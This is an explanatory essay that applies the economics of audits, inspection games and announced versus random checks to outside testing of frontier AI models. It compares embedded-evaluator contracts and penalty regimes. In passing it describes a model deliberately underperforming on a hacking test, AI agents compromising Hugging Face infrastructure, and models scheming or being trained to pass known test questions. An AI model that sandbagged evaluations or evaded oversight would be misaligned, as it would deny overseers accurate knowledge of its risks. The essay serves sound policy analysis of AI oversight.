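# The economics of auditing, certification and inspection, applied to the testing of frontier AI

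## What problem do audits solve, and who plays which part in AI testing?

An audit is a check that one party makes on another for the benefit of someone who cannot do it themselves. Accountants examine a company's books so that shareholders can rely on them, inspectors measure a factory's emissions, and certifiers test electrical goods before shops will stock them. Economists have studied these trades for about half a century as versions of one problem. The party being examined wants a good result, usually knows more than the examiner, and often chooses and pays the examiner, so others need a reason to believe the certificate.

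The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence. A few frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) let outside organisations test those models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon, and dangerous conduct, such as deceiving the people who run them.

### What a check is worth

A developer watches its system through months of training and sees every internal test, so it knows more about the system than anyone else. It also bears only part of the harm the system might do, since most victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, would have no connection to the developer. Together, these two facts give outsiders a reason to want the system inspected. Neither would be enough alone, because a developer that paid for all the damage would act on what it knew, and outsiders who knew as much as the developer could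 forbid dangerous releases.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a test can be worth. Suppose a release earns the developer 100, and an accident would do damage of 1,000, of which the developer would pay a tenth. Four in five systems are safe, with a 1% risk of an accident, and one in five is dangerous, with a 20% risk. Only the developer knows which kind it has. A dangerous system's expected damage is 200, twice what the release earns, but the developer's share is only 20, so it releases the system. It will also call its system safe whichever kind it has, so its claim is not evidence. A regulator that could stop releases but knew only these proportions would calculate an average expected damage of 48, less than the 100 earned, and allow every release. An infallible test would let the regulator stop the one system in five whose release causes a net loss of 100, so the test is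 worth 20 per system tested.

Real tests make two kinds of error. A false clearance passes a dangerous system, as when a model recognises a test of its hacking skills and deliberately underperforms. A false alarm fails or delays a safe one, as when a developer shelves a harmless model because it recited textbook biology that the test scored as weapons expertise. In the example, a test that catches three dangerous systems in four and wrongly fails one safe system in ten is worth only 7.8. A test that catches every dangerous system but fails more than about 28% of the safe ones is worse than no test, because safe systems are much more common.

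If the accident were five times as costly, a regulator without a test would stop every release. An infallible test would then be worth 40, all of it from allowing safe systems to be released, and a developer with a safe system would seek out an auditor voluntarily. Much of the politics of AI testing comes down to which of the two cases people think applies.

### The parts and the vocabulary

In economics, the principal is the party an audit is done for, the agent is the party being audited, and the auditor does the checking. When a nonprofit tests a chatbot before launch, the public is the principal, the developer is the agent, and the nonprofit is the auditor (usually called an evaluator in AI). In the textbook case the principal hires the auditor, but in AI the agent, meaning the developer, usually does.

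The agent can know things that the principal doesn't (hidden knowledge), such as a worrying internal test result that a developer never published. It can also hide how much work it does (hidden effort). For example, the principal may be unable to observe how many of a monitoring system's alerts the developer's staff read.

An auditor's effort can also be hidden from the people who rely on the audit. In July 2026 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators wrote that the volume of material forced them to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents,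 whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers. Readers know how limited the human review was because the investigators disclosed it, and a less candid auditor could have left it out.

An auditor's findings are either hard or soft information. Hard information can be shown to others, and the audited party can hide it but not forge it. An example is a transcript of an AI agent planning a break-in. Soft information is a judgement that nobody else can verify, such as an evaluator's impression, after a week of interviews, that the safety team has no real power to stop a launch. The distinction is less clear in AI than in accounting, because the developer produces the transcripts and hands them over. At OpenAI, investigators received a more complete set only on their last visit, after they had flagged gaps in the data.

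METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the argument by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that the risk of its models sabotaging people's work was very low. The reviewers read internal documents, sent written questions and interviewed staff, but for many of the company's claims they had to assume that the answers were given in good faith.

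### The testing market in late 2026

Until recently an outside evaluator typically received the final checkpoint, the finished version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case against this: some of the worst risks arise while the developer is using the model internally, long before launch. (Apollo Research is an evaluator that specialises in models that scheme against their developers, so it has an interest in the answer, though the Hugging Face incident is a strong argument on its side.)

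According to the excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the old contracts also required testers to get written approval before publishing. Confidential information included the terms of the agreement and anything testers discovered by using unreleased models. OpenAI offered to pay every assessor, though some declined, and no payment depended on results.

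After the Hugging Face incident, AI developers went further in their promises about outside testing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". This new kind of tester, called an embedded evaluator, works inside the developer with access to its internal models, data and staff. But Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the talks that followed, that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October, and that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports.

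Anthropic announced its terms in mid-October, and OpenAI followed on 16 November. The table shows both sets of terms alongside the older arrangement with government institutes and the voluntary accord that the White House brokered.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who controls publication | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | OpenAI | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs | Agreed for each evaluator; OpenAI decides on access | Evaluator writes, OpenAI redacts confidential material | Public report; Transluce's full version goes to a board committee |
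| Anthropic with METR | Anthropic | METR takes no fee | METR, within broad staff-like access | METR, subject to narrowly defined redactions | Public report; Anthropic decides what to do |
| Anthropic with SecureBio and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic pays Accenture | Narrow for SecureBio; still under discussion for Accenture | Anthropic must approve | Anthropic decides what to do |
| UK AI Security Institute and US CAISI | Developer chooses to give access | Government | Depends on the models the developer supplies | Developer summarises findings in its own documents where it sees fit | Developer decides what to do |
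| White House Accord (voluntary) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No legal penalty |

In every private arrangement, the developer picks its examiner. In its arrangement with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, OpenAI also approves the individual staff members, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening is easy to defend because someone working for a rival could steal secrets, but it also lets the company reject people it finds difficult without saying so.

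Funding varies more. METR takes no compensation for risk assessments, though developers give it access and free model usage. By contrast, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, and that Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pooled or government source, neither of which exists yet. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence as a requirement, meaning that an evaluator should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It is hard to see how Accenture meets the second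 of these conditions.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is an odd member of OpenAI's group because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

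Developers can withhold access as well as fees. METR and Redwood, who were not paid, wrote in their Hugging Face report that they worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stood by their findings and said that their edits after OpenAI's feedback removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Still, their disclosure is very direct evidence that the prospect of future access can influence evaluators as a fee can.

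Of the outside evaluators discussed here, METR has the broadest access, through its work at Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers and is reviewing one chapter of one risk report.

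OpenAI's pilots are narrower:

- Apollo Research has six people inside for four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that it has not occurred in internal use, and that the model's visible reasoning would give it away.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) and sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is smaller than the one METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in outline on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
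- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. A fuller assessment should follow in early 2027, with the details still open.

This access still falls short of an employee's. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with pre-approved employees, and if anyone else approaches them, they must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI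 replied that assessors can ask for more names, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The reply is fair as far as it goes, but the limits on interviews matter more than the limits on time. An auditor's easiest way to uncover hidden knowledge is for a staff member to volunteer an awkward fact, and a rule that brings the employer into the conversation will discourage staff from doing so.

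Apollo's terms with OpenAI illustrate the gap between hard and soft information. Apollo cannot publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Attestation turns soft information into hard information, and OpenAI, the company under examination, decides whether to give it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

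Transluce has a similar right, and will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. But it cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Apollo and others see some of the gravest risks in internal use.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the parties agreed in advance which categories of redaction would be allowed.

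An earlier project, separate from the embedded one, shows how redaction can limit what the public can check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic opened internal data and staff interviews to METR, which judged that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have shown competitors a way to go faster. He may well be right about competitors, but the redacted evidence, which was hard when METR saw it, reached the public only in soft form,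 so readers have to trust METR.

**Consequences** is the emptiest column. Transluce's terms let it take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. The terms don't specify any finding that would oblige OpenAI to delay or withdraw a model. Anthropic writes that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility", which is proper but also means that Anthropic keeps the decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on real decisions.

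### Governments and the law

Public testers aren't paid by the companies whose models they test, but they still depend on those companies for access. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said in July 2025 that it had worked with the US and UK institutes as well as private laboratories, and that it had given outside assessors early and near-final versions of its o3 model. It said it reports their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant". By this account, outside assessors get access at the company's discretion.

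The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September 2026, does little to change this. The one-page accord lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but has nothing on how to conduct the reviews, so a developer could apparently comply with either a six-week visit or a permanent office. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic cites its pledge under the accord to work with external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the November pilots as support for its own commitments under the accord.

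Legislators have been trying more structured approaches. California's SB 813 provides for the state to designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems, but it reportedly doesn't require developers to use one. Such a scheme puts pressure on developers only if a court, insurer, large customer or someone else treats unverified developers worse than verified ones. AB 1405, a Californian bill introduced in 2025, sought to put AI auditors on a state register. Illinois (in SB 315), Connecticut (with a pilot) and members of Congress (in a bill called the FRONTIER AI Act) have also taken up outside checks on AI.

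In all these arrangements, the economic models depend on three variables: who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor can prove to others, and whether its errors are ever discovered. The developers and evaluators spent the autumn of 2026 negotiating the first two, but no contract can settle whether errors are discovered. A developer will complain about a false alarm within the week, while a false clearance on a catastrophic risk may go unnoticed for years.

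## How often must a regulator check, and how large must the penalty be?

The developer in the earlier example released its dangerous system because it would pay only a tenth of the damage. A regulator can change that calculation by inspecting and fining. Gary Becker worked out how much of each it needs in a 1968 essay, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). He assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by using their time and money another way. It follows that a firm that cares only about its average profit complies when the probability of detection times the penalty exceeds its gain from the violation.

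Suppose that skipping a safeguard, such as a month of testing by hired hackers, is worth $50m to a developer because it can release its model sooner, and that the penalty is $200m. To deter this, the regulator must detect more than a quarter of violations. If the penalty were $2bn, it would need to detect only just over one in forty. Becker pointed out that raising the fine and detecting fewer violations saves money, since inspectors and courts use up resources while a fine only transfers money. If offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy in his model is a detection rate close to zero and an enormous fine.

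Inspection errors are one good reason not to set the penalty that high. Suppose an inspection catches three in four violators and wrongly fails one in ten compliant firms. Complying then lowers a firm's chance of a fine by only 65 percentage points per inspection, so at the $200m penalty the regulator must inspect about 38% of the time instead of 25%. The $2bn fine would allow far fewer inspections, but each inspection of a compliant firm would cost that firm an average of $200m in wrongful fines.

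Becker also noted a common view among judges that certain punishment deters better than severe punishment. In his model, this is true only of offenders who like risk. A developer that expects to go out of business unless it wins the race to the next model may well like risk.

Even rare detection is enough when compliance costs far less than the penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with the maximum fine for poor safeguards under India's data protection law. A company saves 100 million rupees a year by neglecting safeguards, but risks a fine of 2.5 billion and 1 billion in lost reputation. It complies if there is even a 3% chance of a breach that leads to a sanction, so the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. This result holds only because the fine is 25 times the cost of complying, and frontier AI laws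 don't come close to that ratio.

### The inspector's side of the game

Becker treats the detection rate as something the regulator sets. But inspectors also have reasons not to inspect, and a model called the inspection game accounts for them. A firm decides whether to violate and an inspector decides whether to inspect, each without seeing the other's choice. The version in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) needs only four quantities. In this example, the gain is still $50m and the penalty $200m, an inspection costs $2m, and catching a violation is worth $40m to the inspector, in money or prestige.

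No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the firm were sure to comply, the inspector would save the $2m and stay at home. The firm would then violate, the inspector would start visiting, and the firm would go back to complying. In the only equilibrium both sides act at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing:

- By violating, the firm earns 50 minus 200 times the inspection rate (in $m), and by complying it earns nothing extra. The two are equal when the inspection rate is 50/200, or 25%.
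- By inspecting, the inspector earns 40 times the violation rate, minus 2. Staying at home earns nothing. The two are equal when the violation rate is 2/40, or 5%.

The penalty appears only in the firm's sum, which determines how often the inspector visits. So changing it has a surprising effect:

| Penalty | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| $400m | 12.5% | 5% |
| $200m | 25% | 5% |
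| $100m | 50% | 5% |
| $40m | 100% | 100% |

Doubling the penalty halves the number of inspections and leaves violations as common as before. A heavier penalty makes firms more careful at first, but inspectors then find fewer violations and visit less often, and firms relax again. In the last row, the penalty is smaller than the gain from violating, so the firm violates even when it knows an inspector is coming.

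To reduce violations in this game, a government has to change the inspector's payoffs. If a catch were worth twice as much to the inspector, or a visit cost half as much, the violation rate would fall to 2.5%. Violations rise if the inspector loses more by visiting compliant firms. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same game to train one AI model that writes code and another that checks it, and it penalizes the checker for each audit of work that turns out to be fine. If every visit to a compliant firm cost the inspector in the example a further $10m in complaints and lost goodwill, the violation rate would rise from 5% to 24%. Evaluators who depend on developers for access face the same kind of loss when they test a compliant developer.

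Agarwal and colleagues avoid the equilibrium by adjusting both models' rewards during training, which cut confident wrong answers on programming benchmarks by as much as 52%. Their method assumes that a designer sets both models' rewards, but a regulator cannot set what a developer earns from an early release.

One other way out of the paradox is to give the inspector a share of the fine. In the example, a catch is worth a fifth of the penalty to the inspector, and if it were always worth a fifth, doubling the penalty would halve the violation rate. Ishikawa and Fontanari found another way out by simulating limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. Chance eventually makes one behaviour take over, and violations usually disappear when the penalty is either high or barely above the gain from violating. Intermediate penalties work least well. The result is hard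 to apply to a few AI developers because it describes which habit spreads through a population in the long run. It also doesn't hold when inspectors are very scarce compared with the people they inspect.

### Random checks and the promise to make them

A regulator that oversees 100 firms like the one above would spend $200m a year to inspect them all. Inspecting the same 26 every year would cost $52m, but the other 74 would violate the rules. Inspecting 26 chosen at random each year would cost the same amount and deter all 100, because each would face a 26% chance of a $200m penalty for violating the rules.

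In 1979, Robert Townsend studied contracts in which one side can verify the other's report only at a cost, and recognised that random checks could do better than a fixed rule. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that when the reporting party dislikes risk, the best contract audits at random and rewards those whose audited reports prove truthful. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the data and human feedback used to train AI models, on the grounds that attackers who spot a pattern in the checks will work around it. The adversary there is someone corrupting the data, so a developer would be in the inspector's position.

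Random inspection works only if the regulator keeps inspecting when it finds nothing. If a 26% rate deters everybody, each visit costs $2m and catches no one, and a regulator under budget pressure will be tempted to cancel visits. Firms that expect cancellations will break the rules. Michael Graetz, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde built this problem into a model of tax enforcement in 1986. Their tax authority decides whom to audit after the returns have come in, and it audits only if it expects to recover at least what it spends. It would therefore stop auditing if nobody cheated.

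The 5% violation rate in the inspection game also arises because the regulator, which inspects a quarter of firms, can't commit to an inspection rate in advance. If it could commit to inspecting just over a quarter, it would get full compliance while spending practically the same amount. A legislature can make this commitment for the regulator by writing the inspection rate into law and funding inspections separately, so that the inspectors' budget doesn't depend on what they find.

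Some recent models assume that the auditor can commit to a testing policy in advance. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), for example, the auditor sets in advance the probability of auditing each possible report. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares auditors with and without this power. AI operators in its model must remove people's personal data from trained models on request, but would rather do so superficially because thorough removal makes a model worse. An auditor that commits to how intensively it will test always does better by its own standards, but whether the public benefits depends on the auditor's aims. If it cares mostly about fine revenue and costs, it uses the commitment to test less, and operators remove less data.

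Lin and colleagues also found in simulations that raising fines improves compliance sharply at first and then barely changes it. They calibrated the simulations on a handwriting classifier with 7,850 parameters and assumed that the auditor knows how much removing data harms the model. A regulator would struggle to find out the equivalent for a frontier system.

### When the law caps the fine

American environmental regulators in the 1970s and 1980s rarely inspected most firms and fined them even less often, yet firms seemed to comply most of the time. Winston Harrington argued in 1988 that this could happen because regulators could treat firms differently according to their records, an effect he called enforcement leverage.

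If a firm gains $50m a year by violating and the fine is capped at $40m, no constant inspection rate can deter it. Suppose instead that the regulator sorts firms into a watched list and a trusted list. It inspects every watched firm each year, fines violators $40m and moves firms that pass to the trusted list. It inspects one in five trusted firms each year and moves violators back to the watched list without a fine. A firm that always violates stays on the watched list and pays $40m a year. It does better to comply for one year, at a cost of $50m, and then violate until an inspector catches it, which takes five years on average. This costs the firm about $8m a year on average, and it complies one year in six, whereas under a constant inspection rate it would never comply.

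More frequent visits to trusted firms would raise that share, but no system of lists could push it above 80% in this example, because a firm that violated every year would never pay more than $40m a year on average. Partial compliance is valuable when the harm depends on total emissions, but it is much less reassuring in a developer that has to be careful with every dangerous model.

*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) studies operators who run AI models for others and forfeit a deposit if an audit catches them cheating. It argues that an audit rate that rises with a suspicion score can keep them honest even when the deposit is too small for any constant rate to do so.

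Leverage depends on the regulator discovering a first violation. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a firm that reports to an auditor over 12 rounds. One of their auditors checks two fixed rounds and, if it finds a suspicious gap, every round after that. A firm that knows the two rounds can report honestly in them, never trigger the extra checks, and misreport in the other ten. If an auditor picks its rounds at random and keeps them secret, it checks some of the rounds in which the firm misreports. The simulation leaves out payoffs, so it shows which tactics get past which schedules but not whether a firm would find them worthwhile.

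### What happened when regulators inspected more

California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected firms later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, with no sign of lost jobs or sales. Random selection makes this strong evidence that visits work. But both groups had faced the same odds of a visit, so the comparison can't measure the effect of the threat of inspection, which Becker's condition is about. The inspected firms may have had fewer injuries because they learned where their hazards were.

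J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes a trial in Gujarat, in western India, that tested the effect of inspecting plants more often. Researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to get more inspections. Each of the 481 was due one guaranteed inspection a year and had a 66% chance of another in each remaining quarter, or about three a year on average. The regulator could not choose where the extra inspections went. In preliminary results, 3ie (2019), an organisation that supported the trial, reported that annual inspections had roughly doubled from two to four per plant and that inspectors were citing more violations.

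Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, found that extra inspections of randomly chosen plants raised compliance only slightly. They think this was because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose for itself. When it could choose, the regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. In a model they fitted to the data, inspections targeted by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

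This is consistent with the case for random audits. The 100 firms in the example were identical, but a regulator with some idea of who is violating should visit those firms more often while keeping its visits to the others unpredictable. Duflo and colleagues also concluded that the Gujarat regulator's information was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An AI regulator might begin in a similar position, suspecting a few developers but having little evidence to confirm it.

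### Penalties for frontier developers

So few companies train frontier models that a regulator could inspect all of them. If ten developers each made four major releases a year, forty inspections at $2m each would cost $80m, about a fifth of what Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest annually in evaluation capacity. Selecting records at random would still be useful inside each company, because no outsider could read the records of every training run and internal deployment, as METR and Redwood found after the Hugging Face incident.

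The size of the penalty is a bigger problem than the frequency of checks. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15m if that is higher. Three per cent of turnover is about eleven days' revenue, so if a new model raises a developer's revenue by a tenth, the fine equals about 110 days of the extra revenue. If detection were certain, skipping a safeguard that takes three months would be unprofitable. If the regulator caught only one violation in four, the fine would not deter a developer from skipping a safeguard that takes longer than 27 days. These estimates overstate the gain from skipping safeguards by using revenue instead of profit, but understate it by leaving out the customers and investors that a developer might lose to a faster rival.

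Regulators also seldom impose the maximum fine. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that only 1.3% of investigations by EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to fines, many of which were later reduced. Some of those investigations presumably found nothing wrong, so a violator's chance of being fined is higher than 1.3%, but the expected fine is still likely to be far below the statutory maximum.

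American state fines are much smaller. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, caps civil penalties at $1m per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, caps them at $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. A single fine of this size would not deter a developer that stood to gain $50m, however often the regulator inspected (see the last row of the table). The fine could still deter if it drove customers away, but at a 25% detection rate the developer would have to expect to lose about $200m in business if caught.

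A regulator that can block a release can deter violations more strongly, because a developer caught in time also loses the gain. If the developer in the example lost its $50m gain as well as paying the $200m fine, an inspection rate of 20% would be enough to deter it. With a fine of only $1m, the rate would have to be 98%, which would be impractical for factories but is feasible for ten AI companies. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider withdraw or recall a model, but a recall after launch takes away only part of the gain and does not address risks from internal use.

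A threat just strong enough to deter cheating still leaves a determined violator a large chance of success. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models rivals who agree to hold back AI development and monitor each other. In its starting case, they have 12 months to discover a secret advance, and an average of 0.032 findings a month is enough to make cheating no more attractive than cooperating. At that rate, a party that cheated anyway would get away with it about 68% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take roughly eight times as many findings. Deterrence at the lower rate depends on each party calculating its payoffs as the paper assumes, and a developer overconfident about its own AI's safety may not.

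In the same model, monitoring has an upper limit, above which it burdens the parties so much that they would rather not join the agreement. Frontier developers mostly let evaluators in voluntarily, so they can already refuse if inspections become too demanding.

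## Should checks be announced in advance?

Random inspections deterred all 100 firms in the earlier example only because no firm knew whether it was on that year's list. AI testing is rarely a surprise, because the developer decides when to hand over a model and often knows what the evaluator will look for. Advance notice usually weakens a check, but sometimes makes it more effective.

### Speed traps and school exams

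*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses the example of speeding drivers to show when announcing checks helps. Police can't watch every road. If they announce which roads they will watch, drivers slow down there and speed elsewhere. If the police don't announce this, drivers face the same chance of a fine on every road, so they slow down either everywhere or nowhere.

Suppose a developer's model has ten possible hazards, each costing $1m to fix, and an evaluator can test for only two. If the evaluator announces which two, and the penalty for failing a test is more than $1m, the developer fixes those two and ignores the other eight. If the evaluator chooses at random and keeps the choice secret, each hazard has a 20% chance of being tested. A $6m penalty then makes the expected cost of leaving a hazard unfixed $1.2m, so the developer fixes all ten. With a $4m penalty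 the expected cost is only $0.8m, so the developer fixes none.

| Penalty per failed test | Safe hazards if the evaluator names the two | Safe hazards if the choice is secret | Safe hazards if the evaluator picks two from a published list of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $4m | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| $6m | 2 | 10 | 7 |

So secrecy is better when penalties are strong and worse when they are weak. With a $4m penalty, the evaluator can do better than either policy by publishing a shortlist of seven hazards and secretly testing two of them. Each listed hazard then has a 29% chance of being tested, which is just enough to make neglect unprofitable. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) used similar logic to show that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional bursts of heavy surveillance.

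The cost of complying matters as much as the penalty. Lazear concluded that students who find learning hard should know exactly what the exam will cover, because otherwise they may not study at all. If a test covers two of ten hazards, the penalty is $6m and each fix costs a small developer $2m, the developer would fix two hazards when the test is announced and none when it is secret.

However, a driver who slows down for a speed trap really is driving slowly, whereas a developer that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them without removing the hazard. An evaluator that wants the benefit of advance notice should therefore announce which hazards it will test but keep the questions secret.

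### Random visits and regular ones

A regulator must also decide when to inspect. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, modelled a firm whose income depends on its reputation, meaning the public's estimate of its quality. Quality is either high or low and changes at random times. Effort makes high quality more likely. Outsiders can't see effort, but an inspection reveals the firm's current quality to everyone. The regulator wants the firm to make full effort at all times, with as few inspections as possible.

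A firm makes the effort to keep quality high only if the next inspection is close enough. The further away it is, the less the firm values a good result, and the more likely it is that today's quality will have changed by then. For the firm to keep making the effort, the expected value of e^(−(r+λ)T) must always be at least k(r+λ)/λ. Here T is the time until the next inspection, r is the firm's discount rate, λ is the rate at which quality can change, and k is the cost of effort as a share of what a perfect reputation earns.

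With r at 0.1 a year, λ at 0.9 a year and k at 0.45, the threshold is one half. On a fixed schedule, the firm's incentive is weakest just after a visit, so the regulator has to visit every 8.3 months, or about 1.4 times a year. If visits are random and equally likely on any day, the incentive never weakens, and an average of one visit a year is enough.

Random timing is therefore a cheaper way to deter, but the regulator learns less from it, because some visits come soon after the last one, when it already has a good idea of the firm's quality. A regulator that mainly wants information should visit at regular intervals, so that it has time to become uncertain again between visits. Varas and colleagues give the example of aircraft safety checks, where finding a fault in time can prevent a disaster.

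When both purposes matter, the best policy combines scheduled and random inspections. After each inspection, a firm gets a fixed holiday from further ones. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest in a pool for random inspection. With the numbers above and a six-month holiday, it would inspect 65% of firms as soon as the holiday ended and visit those in the pool at an average rate of once a year. This comes to about 1.2 visits per firm each year.

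The model assumes that the regulator can commit to its policy and that the firm cares more about its reputation than about fines. The second assumption fits frontier developers only if evaluators can publish what they find, though it helps that developers face only modest legal fines. The model also assumes that inspections reveal true quality. If a firm can fake quality for a week, regular visits are worse than the model predicts.

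The answer can also change when a firm can report its own lapses. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, found that predictable, periodic inspections then produce the most compliance, and that the regulator should suspend inspections until a disclosed lapse ends.

### What firms do when they see the inspector coming

The US Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure particulate air pollution only one day in six, and publishes the dates a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 and found that particulate pollution around these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on other days. The gap disappeared after a monitor was retired, and sites that measured every day had no such gap, so the weather or the working week is unlikely to explain it.

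The gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days averaged only 1.6%, but it was over 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit and almost zero after a spell of clean air. Local governments, which face sanctions if their counties exceed the limit, seem to have contributed to the gap. Zou found that on monitored days, cities were 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less.

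Unannounced monitoring would have cost the EPA more, and it chose a fixed cycle partly because random dates are harder to administer. Monitoring a site daily costs about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six, so the one-in-six schedule saved about $12m a year across roughly 600 sites.

Even a little warning can change what an inspector finds. In Las Vegas, one inspector often visits several restaurants in the same casino or shopping mall, and all but the first can guess that an inspection is coming. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) used 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants to compare each restaurant's results when it was inspected first with its results when it was inspected later. When a restaurant was first, inspectors gave it 21% more demerits and cited it for 31% more critical violations, the kind most directly linked to food poisoning. The difference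 was concentrated in violations that staff could fix quickly. Makofske suggests sending teams that inspect several restaurants at the same time.

A longer warning had a larger effect in Maricopa County, Arizona. During the pandemic, the county inspected kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video call, at prearranged times. Inspectors miss some things on video, so Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, tracked five violations that inspectors test for both on video and in person. The video inspections found 53% fewer of them, relative to earlier levels and to on-site inspections elsewhere at the time. When inspectors returned in person, they found 28% more violations of all kinds than before the pandemic, apparently because the kitchens had become less careful once they expected a warning.

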